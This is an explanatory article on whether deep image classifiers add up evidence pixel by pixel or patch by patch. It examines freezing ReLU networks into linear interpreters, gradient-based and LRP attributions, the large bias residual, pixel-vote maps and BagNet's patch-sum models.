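# Do image classifiers add up evidence pixel by pixel?

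## What it means for a classifier to add up pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and picks one label for it from a fixed set, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. The input is a list of numbers, with one per pixel if the image is grey and three per pixel (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, also called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step usually converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the prediction stays the same.

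Most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of weights. Training tunes these weights on labelled examples, but it is hard to tell from them why a network classified a given photograph as "gazelle". One simple explanation is that the network adds up evidence. Each pixel counts a little for or against each class, and the network picks the class with the largest total. A 2019 study that froze the non-linear units of trained classifiers arrived at a version of this explanation, in which each pixel contributes a vote for a class. Whether the explanation is right depends on whether "adding up pixels" refers to an algebraic fact that holds for almost any network built from the usual parts, or to a much stronger claim that is false for nearly all of them.

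### Where the sum is the computation

In a linear classifier the description is literally true. Each class has one weight per pixel, and its score is

score = (weight 1 × pixel 1) + (weight 2 × pixel 2) + … + (weight K × pixel K) + bias

where K is the number of pixel values. The bias is a constant that training sets and that enters the score whatever the image shows.

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained a classifier of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. All the biases were held at zero, so each class score was simply the sum of the products. For any image, the products can be displayed as one map per class, showing how much each pixel contributed to that class's score. In an image of a 3, nearly all the pixels of the digit add to the score for class 3. In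 an image of a 6, most of the pixels subtract from the score for class 1. The maps show the exact terms the classifier adds up, not an interpretation made afterwards.

### What a deep network does differently

The most common deep image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolution layer slides a small filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and sums the products. This step is linear, and a stack of linear steps is also linear, so a network made only of convolutions would be a linear classifier.

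The ReLU, a unit that passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, changes this. Networks place ReLUs between their convolution layers, so whether a given unit passes anything on depends on the image. The layers also have biases. Many networks add batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the values inside a layer using their mean and variance over a batch of training images, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the mean and variance are fixed, so the step becomes a fixed rescaling plus a constant. Grabska-Barwińska treats this constant as an effective bias, equal to β − γ × mean / √(variance + ε), where β and γ are the learned shift and scale and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

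All these parts share a property that matters for the question of adding. Chen, Saporta and colleagues (2019), in *Delving Deep into Interpreting Neural Nets with Piece-Wise Affine Representation*, point out that convolution, ReLU, pooling (a step that replaces a block of values by its average or its maximum) and batch normalization are each piecewise affine. Within a certain range of inputs, each is a weighted sum plus a constant, and a chain of such steps is again piecewise affine. Suppose, then, that one feeds in an image, notes which units are on and which are off, and freezes them in that state. What remains is a linear system, the linear interpreter for that image:

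class scores = F × image + r

The filter matrix F holds one weight per pixel and class, and the residual r holds one constant per class. The weights for a class are the slopes of its score with respect to the pixels. The constant is the score minus the weighted sum of the pixels. Computing both takes little computation, since one backward pass through the network gives the weights for a class.

The formula has the same form as the linear classifier's, except that F and r depend on the image. Images that turn on the same units, and so share the same F and r, form a linear region.

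### Gradient times input

Because the slopes act as weights, one can assign each pixel a share of a deep network's score by multiplying the pixel's value by the slope of the score with respect to it, a method called gradient times input. For a colour image, a pixel's share is the sum of the products for its three colour channels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the method as the natural carry-over from linear models, where practitioners routinely look at coefficient times feature value when they debug a prediction. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) also interprets it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. That estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the input goes to zero.

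A set of pixel contributions is complete if the contributions sum to the class score. Gradient times input is complete by construction in the zero-bias digit classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that it is also complete in a deep ReLU network without biases. In such a network, multiplying the whole image by a positive number k multiplies every score by k, and for any function with this property, the products of slope and input sum to the function's value. In a network with biases, the sum differs from the score by r. Srinivas and Fleuret also showed that r is the sum, over every bias in the network, of the bias times the slope of the score with respect to that bias.

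A network with one input and one ReLU shows how large the missing part can be. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives the input a contribution of 0, and the whole score comes from the biases.

A looser form of completeness requires the contributions to sum to the difference between the image's score and that of a baseline, a reference image that stands for "nothing there". For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's slope along that line, and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel. The results always add up to the difference in scores. For the flattening function above, the method assigns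 the input its full contribution of 1.

Gradient times input also has an implicit baseline of zero, because a pixel of value zero always gets a contribution of zero. LeCun, Cortes and Burges specify in *The MNIST Database* that a value of zero is blank background and 255 is full ink. If the coding were reversed, a linear classifier with the signs of its weights flipped and a suitable bias would produce the same scores, but the contributions would all lie on the blank background.

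### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who holds that a classifier "sums pixels" may mean any of these:

- (a) For this image, the score can be written as a sum of pixel contributions, perhaps with a constant left over.
- (b) The same sum, with the same weights, predicts the score when the image changes.
- (c) One fixed set of weights serves all images.

Claim (c) implies the other two. Claim (a) implies very little, because any number can be divided into parts that add up to it. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced a widely used way to divide scores, but warned that such a decomposition is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. Their counterexample takes an additive classifier and gives each input a share of the score in proportion to the absolute size of its term. The shares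 add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, even for inputs whose terms had the opposite sign.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, call their decomposition exact and unique, and they are also right, because only one F and one r reproduce the network's scores throughout the linear region around an image. But ruling out the alternatives requires the neighbouring images, so the uniqueness already depends, to a small extent, on claim (b).

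Completeness does not close the gap either. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a function of two inputs that equals x1 + 3·x2 while both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 once both exceed 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns x1 and x2 contributions of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). Each pair sums to the output. Yet the function is 3·x1 + x2 at all three points, so a small change in x1 always affects the output three times as much as an equal change in x2. Someone who went by the contributions at (1.5, 1.5) would expect x2 to matter more. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no map with one number per pixel can both account for the score and stay the same throughout a linear region, whatever method produces it. This is because a linear function of K pixels has K weights and a constant, which is one more value than K numbers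 can hold.

Claim (c) is the easiest to test. A network that satisfied it would be a linear classifier, so it could do no better than the best linear classifier for the same task, and linear classifiers do very poorly on photographs. In the 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Andrej Karpathy trained one on 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, after shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels. With 12.3 million weights, it put the right class first for about 3.0% of images and in its top five for about 10%. The fourteen highest-ranked convolutional networks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) put the right class first for 79% to 83%, and Peychev, Müller and colleagues note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models exceed 95% under cleaned-up labels. Karpathy searched only briefly over training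 settings and used small images, so a linear classifier can surely do better than 3.0%, but it would have to be about 25 times as accurate to match the convolutional networks.

The gap is smaller on smaller images, but it remains. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports a 59.70% error for a linear classifier on raw pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. On MNIST, the linear classifier in LeCun and colleagues' table is wrong on 12.0% of test digits, compared with 1.7% for the weakest convolutional network listed and 0.23% for the strongest. Linear classifiers can do somewhat better on MNIST than the one in that table, and *Experimental observation on a low-rank tensor model for eigenvalue problems* (2023) reports one with about 92% accuracy.

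No linear classifier can label every MNIST training image correctly, however well it is trained. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, used linear programming to check whether a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant could separate the training images of each pair of digits. No such sum exists for 7 of the 45 pairs, including 3 and 5, and 4 and 9. If a linear classifier labeled every 3 and every 5 correctly, the difference between its scores for the two digits would be such a sum. So a network that labels all the training images correctly cannot be adding up pixels with one fixed set of weights.

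Still, there is some truth in claim (c). In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for at each stage of training, on tasks with two possible answers. Early in training, a linear classifier could account for nearly all of it. Later the network outperformed the linear classifier, while still getting most of the same images right. On one task, telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, an 18-layer network passed 90% accuracy, although no linear classifier is very accurate. They add that the network need not be linear even in the early phase, because its answers only have to agree with a linear classifier's on most images.

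### A network with two pixels

That leaves claim (b), the one most worth arguing about. A network small enough to work by hand shows how it can fail while claim (a) holds exactly. Let the image have two pixels, x1 and x2, and let there be two ReLU units and two classes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score A = h1 + h2 + 0.5
- score B = 0.5·h1 + 3·h2

For the image (1, 2), the first unit is on, with h1 = 2, and the second is off because its input is 1 − 2 = −1. The scores are therefore A = 2.5 and B = 1, and the network picks A. Freezing the units in this state means replacing h1 by x1 + x2 − 1 and h2 by zero. Score A becomes x1 + x2 − 0.5, so its row of F is (1, 1) and its r is −0.5. Score B becomes 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5, so its row is (0.5, 0.5) and its r is also −0.5. The pixels contribute 1 and 2 to A, and 0.5 and 1 to B. Subtracting 0.5 from each total gives exactly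 the original scores.

Next change the image and keep the frozen weights.

| Image (x1, x2) | Frozen sum for A | Frozen sum for B | Network's A | Network's B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (1.5, 2) | 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 1.25 |
| (4, 1) | 4.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 11 |

The small step to (1.5, 2) switches no unit, so the frozen sum is still exact. It stays exact as long as x1 is below x2 and the two pixels add up to more than 1. At (4, 1) the second unit is on, with h2 = 3. Both frozen sums are now too low, and they favour A, while the network picks B by a wide margin. In real networks, how long the frozen sum stays exact depends on how far an image can move before units start to switch.

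Freezing the network again at (4, 1) gives another perfect decomposition, with rows (2, 0) for A and (3.5, −2.5) for B, and r still at −0.5. The second pixel counted in favour of B at (1, 2) but counts against B at (4, 1). The first decomposition did not show this because the unit that compares the two pixels was off and contributed nothing to F. The residual can also change. At (0.2, 0.3) both units are off, so every entry of F is zero and all of A's score of 0.5 comes from the bias.

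## The view that each pixel votes for a class

Freezing works on full-sized classifiers as well as on a network with two pixels. In *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019) froze a range of well-known ImageNet classifiers. Based on the results, they proposed that each pixel votes for a label independently of the other pixels, and the label with the most votes wins. They present this as the strategy the networks follow, which is a stronger claim than saying that a score can be written as a sum.

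### Passing the score back to the pixels

Bach and colleagues had divided class scores among pixels four years earlier. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts at the output with the whole score and works back to the image one layer at a time. At each unit it splits the amount that has arrived there among the unit's inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. If input i contributes z_i to a unit whose total, bias included, is z, then

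amount passed to input i = (z_i / z) × amount at the unit

An input that feeds several units collects an amount from each of them. The amounts that reach the image are the pixel contributions.

For the image (1, 2), score A in the two-pixel network from the previous section is 2.5. The first hidden unit contributes 2 and the bias contributes 0.5, so LRP passes 2 back to that unit. The unit's total of 2 is the sum of 1 from the first pixel, 2 from the second and −1 from its bias. LRP therefore assigns 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the first pixel and 2/2 × 2 = 2 to the second.

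Gradient times input gave the same two numbers because the two methods are equivalent here. Suppose the amount at every unit in one layer equals the unit's value times the slope of the class score with respect to it. For a ReLU that is on, the value equals the total z, so the division by z cancels it. Each input then receives its value times the connecting weight times the unit's slope. Adding this up over all the units that the input feeds gives the input's value times its own slope, so the same relation holds in the next layer down. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a short derivation along these lines. Shrikumar and colleagues had already proved the result in 2016, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues fitted it into a wider family of methods in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural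 Networks* (2017). The equality holds when ReLUs are the only non-linear units and the totals include the biases. Many versions of LRP also add a small constant to z to avoid dividing by a number near zero, and the equality is then exact only as that constant shrinks to zero.

Bach and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits make a good case that pixels' contributions carry information about classes. One of their networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 ReLUs and reached 99.2% accuracy. They coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1 so that blank areas could contribute too. In an image of a 4, the gap at the top counted for class 4 and against class 9, which would have a stroke there. They then flipped pixels between black and white. The prediction for the true class fell sharply when they started with the pixels that contributed most to it, but only slowly when they started with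 pixels whose contributions were near zero. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8.

But LRP in this form doesn't pass the whole score back to the image, because a unit's bias takes part of the amount at that unit. Armenta (2026) points out in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that the shortfall for each class is exactly r, as with gradient times input. In classifiers of photographs, r turned out to be most of the score.

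### Freezing a trained network

The freezing procedure comes from work on a different task. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and Zhu (2018), in *Multigrid Backprojection Super-Resolution and Deep Filter Visualization*, used it to study networks that enlarge small images. They ran an image through the network, recorded how much each non-linear unit changed its input, and then fixed that ratio. The 2019 study extended the procedure to other parts of a network:

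- A ReLU becomes a multiplication by 1 wherever it was on for the image, and by 0 wherever it was off.
- Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block, becomes a fixed choice of position. The frozen step passes on the value at the position that won for the image, even if another position now holds a larger one.
- A normalization step that computes a mean and a standard deviation from the image keeps the numbers it found for that image. (Batch normalization is already fixed in a trained classifier.)

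This gives the same linear system as taking slopes for a ReLU network, but not for a network with smooth units. Armenta gives the example of a tanh unit, whose output lies between −1 and 1. At an input of 0.105, the ratio of output to input is 0.9963, while the slope is 0.9891. For this reason, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues prefer the word "freezing" to "linearization". They hold fixed what the network did with the image, and the linear system follows from that.

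The 2018 version had to store the state of every unit, which takes a lot of memory in a large network. The 2019 study avoids this by wrapping each non-linear unit in an extra layer, the LinearScope, which handles two inputs together. The first is the image under study, which passes through the unit as usual. The second is a probe, which the experimenter chooses. The LinearScope processes the probe with the mask or selection that the unit has just computed for the image, so the network runs normally on the image while its frozen copy runs on the probe. If the probe is the image itself, the two outputs must match.

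We can then read off the linear interpreter by choosing suitable probes. A probe of all zeros leaves only r. A probe with a 1 at a single pixel value and zeros elsewhere gives r plus one column of F, which holds the effect of that pixel value on every class score. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes, gives the rows. Each row has the shape of an image and holds the weights of all the pixels for one class. For a classifier, computing F by rows takes far less computation than by columns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so F has that many columns, but it has only one row for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

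The zero probe gives r, which describes what the biases add while the units are in the state that the photograph put them in. A test with a black image can give different scores because it can change that state. In the two-pixel network frozen at (1, 2), the zero probe gives −0.5 for both classes because the first hidden unit stays on and passes its bias of −1 forward. In the unfrozen network, a black image switches that unit off, and the scores are 0.5 and 0.

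### Where F and r come from

For a network whose layers form a single chain, one can write out both parts. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds its biases b and applies its non-linear units. After freezing, the ReLUs amount to a mask of ones and zeros. Let V stand for a layer's weights after masking and d for its biases after masking. Then each frozen layer computes V × input + d, and three such layers give

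scores = V3 (V2 (V1 × image + d1) + d2) + d3

Multiplying out the brackets gives

scores = V3 V2 V1 × image + V3 V2 d1 + V3 d2 + d3

The filter matrix F is V3 V2 V1, the product of all the weight matrices with the switched-off units removed. The remainder r contains one term per layer, which is that layer's masked biases carried forward through all the layers above it. Adding layers makes the formula longer but doesn't change its form.

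VGG and AlexNet, two older designs, are chains of this kind. ResNet and DenseNet also have connections that skip layers, which the simple product does not cover. In Armenta's general version, the entry of F for a pixel and a class is a sum over all paths through the network from that pixel to that class. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the ratios of the units along it. The bias term is the same sum over paths that begin at a bias. Armenta arranges the result as a table with one row per class, one column per pixel value and one more column for the biases. Each pixel column holds the entry of F times the pixel value, so each row adds up to the class score.

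*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar treatment to the language models Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, one input at a time, and reproduces their outputs with a relative error of about one in a million. An exact linear rewriting for one input is therefore not evidence that a model uses any particular strategy, so the argument for pixel votes has to come from what F and r look like.

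### No template, and a large residual

In networks that enlarge images, r is small. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues initially guessed that if r were also small in classifiers, the simplest way to get a high score for the right class would be to match a template. The row of F for "cougar" would look like the cougar in the photograph, so multiplying the two would give a large number.

The rows looked nothing like templates. The same probes did find templates in a network that turns photographs of building fronts into maps of labelled parts, where single pixels at corners and edges triggered whole window-shaped boxes in the output. The analysis also correctly returned the same weights at every position for bicubic enlargement, a standard method with fixed weights. So the lack of templates in the ImageNet classifiers is probably real.

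The result for r was more surprising. The table gives r's average share of the class score over 100 ImageNet validation images and the standard deviation across images, both taken from the appendix of the paper by Navarrete Michelini and colleagues.

| Architecture | Share of the score due to r (%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.5 ± 15.8 |
| SqueezeNet | version 1.0: 80.7 ± 11.5; version 1.1: 84.3 ± 11.0 |
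| VGG without batch normalization | 11 layers: 82.2 ± 14.1; 13: 82.1 ± 13.3; 16: 84.2 ± 12.0; 19: 85.5 ± 10.9 |
| VGG with batch normalization | 11 layers: 84.5 ± 12.6; 13: 85.1 ± 12.5; 16: 86.2 ± 12.9; 19: 85.8 ± 13.6 |
| ResNet | 18 layers: 80.5 ± 13.9; 34: 83.7 ± 12.9; 50: 82.0 ± 16.4; 101: 80.2 ± 13.6; 152: 81.1 ± 16.9 |
| Inception v3 | 91.6 ± 8.0 |
| DenseNet | 121 layers: 94.6 ± 4.5; 161: 95.0 ± 4.0; 169: 94.4 ± 4.4; 201: 94.0 ± 4.8 |

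The paper's main text links a larger share to better benchmark results, but the full table offers little support for this. Among the five ResNets, the 34-layer network has the largest share and the 152-layer network ranks only third. According to the appendix, the pattern holds only within the VGG and SqueezeNet families. The differences between families are clearer, with every DenseNet at 94% or more and every ResNet below 84%. The size of r does not measure how much the classifiers need their biases.

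Because r is a sum of one term per layer, the team could also measure each layer's contribution. In the VGG networks without batch normalization, most of r came from the early layers, before the first pooling step, and from the layers just before the final fully connected ones, which combine information from the whole image. In the 19-layer network, these were the first two layers, whose contribution varied a lot between images, and the last three before the fully connected layers. In the versions with batch normalization, the early peak disappeared and the main contribution came from just before the fully connected layers.

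The layer a bias contribution comes from matters because units in later layers respond to more of the image. A unit in an early layer has a small receptive field, so its bias contribution reflects local detail such as an edge or a patch of colour, while a contribution from a late layer reflects much larger parts of the scene.

### From biases to votes

For each class, r is a single number with no location, which is why Navarrete Michelini and colleagues call its large size discouraging for anyone who wants to explain a decision pixel by pixel. The masked biases in the formula for r do have locations, however. The biases are the same for every image, but the masks change. A masked bias in a convolution layer is a small picture, with the bias value wherever the unit was on and zero wherever it was off, so it records where in the photograph the layer's filters responded. If r is most of the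 score, much of the information about the image may be in these pictures, and a method that uses only F would miss it.

The team therefore sent each layer's masked biases back to the image by multiplying them by the transposed frozen weights of that layer and every earlier one. This gives one map per layer, the same size as the image. They added these maps to the part of the score that comes directly from the image, then rescaled the total so that its pixels sum to the class score. They called the result a "pixel discussion".

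These maps were hard to read. Positive and negative values alternated from one pixel to the next almost everywhere. The strongest values lay on the object in some photographs, such as those of a wolf and a taxi, but outside it in those of a harvester and a soup bowl. The team noted that LRP studies had produced similar images.

The maps became clearer when the researchers compared them across classes. They counted each pixel as a vote for the class whose map gave it the highest value. To show the votes for a class, they masked every other pixel in the photograph. The votes for the top class fell on the object, covering the distinctive features of a cougar in one photograph and the whole of a vehicle in another. Votes for the runners-up also landed in sensible places: "espresso" on the liquid in a soup bowl, "hay" on the hay around a harvester, and "digital clock" on a square plug.

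Work on LRP gives some independent support for comparing classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that LRP maps do not discriminate between classes. In *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), the maps for an image's top three classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. Both recommend contrasting the map for one class with a map for the other classes, to remove what the maps share. If most of each map is common to all the classes, that would explain why a single map looks like noise and a comparison brings out the object.

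### A bias map that is the same for every class

Whether the votes mean what they seem to mean depends on how the maps treat the biases. The appendix prints the formula. In the notation used above, with T for a transposed matrix and with three layers, it reads

map ∝ Fᵀ + V1ᵀ d1 + V1ᵀ V2ᵀ d2 + V1ᵀ V2ᵀ V3ᵀ d3

where the sign ∝ means "equal up to a scale factor". There is a small puzzle in how it begins. The main text says that the bias maps are added to F times the image, but the formula has only F, which would be the slopes without the pixel values. This may be no more than a slip.

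A more serious problem is that the hidden-layer bias terms, as printed, produce the same map for "cougar", "lion" and the other 998 classes. The term V1ᵀ d1 contains only the first layer's biases and weights, and the second layer's term contains that layer's biases and the weights of the first two layers. Neither includes the final layer's weights, which are the only weights that distinguish one class from another, so only the part from F, and possibly the output layer's biases, can differ between classes.

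In r itself, the hidden biases do depend on the class, because the network carries them forward through the final layer. In the two-pixel network, the hidden bias of −1 adds −1 to score A but only −0.5 to score B, since B gives the first hidden unit half the weight. Projecting the same bias backwards gives −1 at each pixel for both classes. The two pixels add up to −2, which is not what the bias adds to either score, so the maps need rescaling. A sum that matched the score without rescaling would be a useful check on the method, but any map with a nonzero total can be rescaled to match the score.

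Without the rescaling, the shared map would have no effect on the votes, because adding the same number to a pixel's value for every class does not change which class has the highest value. The hidden biases would drop out, and the votes would depend almost entirely on the part of the score that comes through F, which averaged less than 22% in every network in the table. The votes would then be a poor basis for explaining how the network decides, because biases can raise some class scores more than others. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), which studies networks built so that one matrix per image summarizes them, found that in some of its models the bias terms make up most of the difference between the scores of the top two classes.

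With the rescaling, the shared map does affect the votes, but the effect has little to do with evidence. As an example, take the two-pixel network without the constant of 0.5 in score A, so that the hidden unit's −1 is the only bias. For the image (1, 2), the scores are then 2 for A and 1 for B. The table gives the maps at each step of the construction, using F times the image for the input's part.

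| Step | Pixel values for A | Pixel values for B |
|---|---|---|
| Part from the image | 1, 2 | 0.5, 1 |
| After adding the hidden bias, projected back | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0 |
| After rescaling to the class score | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

Before the rescaling, both pixels have a higher value for A, the class the network picks, than for B. The map for B sums to −0.5, so it has to be multiplied by −2 to sum to a score of 1. This changes the first pixel's value for B from −0.5 to 1, and the pixel now counts as a vote for B even though the image and the network are the same.

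In a large network, the effect could also make the method look better than it is. If the shared map has much larger values than the part that comes through F, the maps for all 1,000 classes are nearly identical, and the rescaling multiplies each by a factor proportional to its class score. The predicted class would then have the highest value, and win the vote, at every pixel where the shared map has the same sign as its total. It would win large parts of the image because its score was already the highest. The remaining pixels would go to the class with the lowest score.

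The published examples do not look like this extreme case. Classes ranked second to fifth also collect votes in places that suit them, which a single shared picture could not produce. Either the part from F had considerable influence, or the team's code tracked the class, which the printed formula does not do. The main text describes projecting back the contributions to each score, which would fit the second explanation. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle this first, because the two versions can give different votes.

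A version that keeps the classes separate is fairly easy to build. Srinivas and Fleuret's split of r already gives each bias's exact contribution to each class, but we still need a rule for dividing that contribution among the pixels. Bach and colleagues divide the bias evenly among the inputs in one of their examples for a simple additive classifier. Applied to the two-pixel network without the constant, this rule gives the pixels 0.5 and 1.5 for A, and 0.25 and 0.75 for B. The values sum to the scores of 2 and 1 with no rescaling, and both pixels vote for A. But a different rule would give different values, and the network doesn't determine which rule is right.

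Mapping contributions separately for each class also doesn't guarantee that they fall on the object. Grabska-Barwińska mapped class-specific bias contributions in the 16-layer VGG network for a photograph of a gazelle, which the network gave a "gazelle" score of 23.7. In most layers the contributions were concentrated on the animal, but in the last convolution layer they were strongest around the edges of the picture, an obvious artefact. That layer comes just before the fully connected layers, where the VGG networks get one of their main bias contributions.

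### Evidence from examples

The evidence for voting itself consists of pictures. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues averaged the residual shares over 100 images, but not the votes. The appendix shows sixteen photographs, each with the votes for two of the 1,000 classes, and the main text has a few more. The two classes are the network's top-ranked class and another from its top five, so the reader cannot see how many pixels went to the other 998. The team writes that the top class "normally" gets the most votes, but gives no figure for how often. In their own test with deliberately corrupted images, the new top class often received few votes.

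The pictures are good evidence that comparing classes at each pixel brings out regions a person would associate with the class, even when the map for a single class looks like noise. They are not enough to show that a network chooses its answer by counting the pixels' votes. For that, the class with the most votes would at least have to match the network's answer on a large set of images, including ones the network gets wrong.

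## The view that evidence adds up over patches

A single pixel may be too small a unit to carry evidence. One brown pixel could belong to a cougar, a soup bowl or a pile of hay, but a square of a few hundred pixels can show an eye, a beak or a patch of fur. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built classifiers that add up evidence over small square patches. They argued that many ordinary networks trained on ImageNet follow a similar strategy, at least in part. On this view, a network can process each patch in a highly non-linear way before it adds the patches' class scores together.

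This also avoids having to divide the biases among pixels, because the biases used in processing a patch are part of that patch's score.

### A network that sees one patch at a time

The idea is older than deep learning. Earlier "bag-of-features" classifiers had a vocabulary of typical local features, counted how often each one occurred in an image without recording where, and passed the counts to a classifier. According to Brendel and Bethge, these methods reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the right class was among the five highest-scoring ones for 75% of images.

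Their own model, BagNet, replaces the vocabulary with a deep network. It is a variant of the 50-layer ResNet with much smaller receptive fields. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width of a receptive field in a network whose layers form a single chain:

width = 1 + sum over layers of (filter width − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

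The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step. With a stride of 1, a unit after two layers of 3-by-3 filters depends on a square 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide, and a 1-by-1 filter adds nothing to that width. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the ResNet's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so each unit in the top convolution layer depends on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The largest of these squares covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

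BagNet then classifies an image in three steps:

1. The network turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns the list into a score for each of the 1,000 classes.
3. The model averages each class's scores over all the patches and picks the class with the highest average.

BagNet uses the same function to turn a patch into scores at every position and in every image. It therefore satisfies a patch version of claim (c), the strongest claim in the first section, with one fixed function of a patch in place of one fixed weight per pixel. Because it sums the patch scores, it ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. BagNet also fails on visual anagrams, in which the same pieces show a different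 object when rearranged.

Despite this, the model is fairly accurate. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the same as AlexNet, and with 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%. Karpathy's linear classifier on raw pixels reached only about 10%, although it used smaller images. Most of the improvement over a weighted sum of pixels can therefore come from processing within small patches.

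Because the sum is exact, we can trace each decision to particular patches. BagNet often recognizes a tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold up the fish. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver "granny smith" because the photograph also showed pieces of green cucumber with apple-like edges.

One experiment in the appendix comes close to actual voting. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's score for a class with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, so only the number of patches above the threshold counted. Unlike a pixel in the previous section's votes, a patch could count for several classes at once. For some thresholds, the 33-pixel model's top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of its accuracy when the scores themselves were added up.

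### Comparing BagNet with ordinary networks

BagNet does well on ImageNet by adding up evidence over patches, but ordinary networks might reach similar answers differently. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared them with BagNet in several ways.

They first correlated BagNet's class scores with those of the 16-layer VGG network. The correlation was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. They call this only a first hint, since it doesn't examine how either network reaches its scores. Any two accurate classifiers tend to give high scores to the same classes. Their finding that BagNet and ordinary networks tend to do well and badly on the same classes has the same limitation.

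Next they tested VGG-16 on "texturised" photographs, which keep the local features of the original but scramble their arrangement. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the images are hard for people to recognize. The scrambled images do keep their fine-scale shapes, however, and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, describes texture as "shape at a fine scale" in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*.

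The result favours the patch view for VGG-16, but the test is a little circular. The scrambling algorithm preserves statistics of a network's hidden units, so it keeps the kind of information that a VGG network computes. Brendel and Bethge could not run the same test on ResNets and DenseNets because the algorithm doesn't work for those networks, for reasons they say nobody fully understands.

The team also checked whether BagNet and ordinary networks rely on the same parts of an image. They used BagNet's patch scores to choose 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about an eighth of the image, and masked them before showing the image to another network. For comparison, they chose squares with methods that had full access to the network being tested. These included integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value for a baseline image. The table gives the average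 probability of the leading class after masking. A lower probability means the method found squares that mattered more to the network.

| Network tested | Integrated gradients | LRP | DeepLIFT | BagNet, 17 pixels | BagNet, 33 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.545 | 0.379 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.614 | 0.479 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
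| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

The 17-pixel BagNet did best in every row, even though it had no access to the network under test. This is good evidence that ordinary networks depend on many of the same local features. It doesn't show that these networks add up the evidence from those features, since a network that combined them in a complicated way would also do worse without them.

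### Masking patches separately and together

A more direct test of adding compares the effect of masking several patches at once with the effects of masking each one alone. Let s be the score for one class and x the image. If evidence adds up over patches, then

s(x) − s(x with all chosen patches masked) = sum over chosen patches i of [s(x) − s(x with only patch i masked)]

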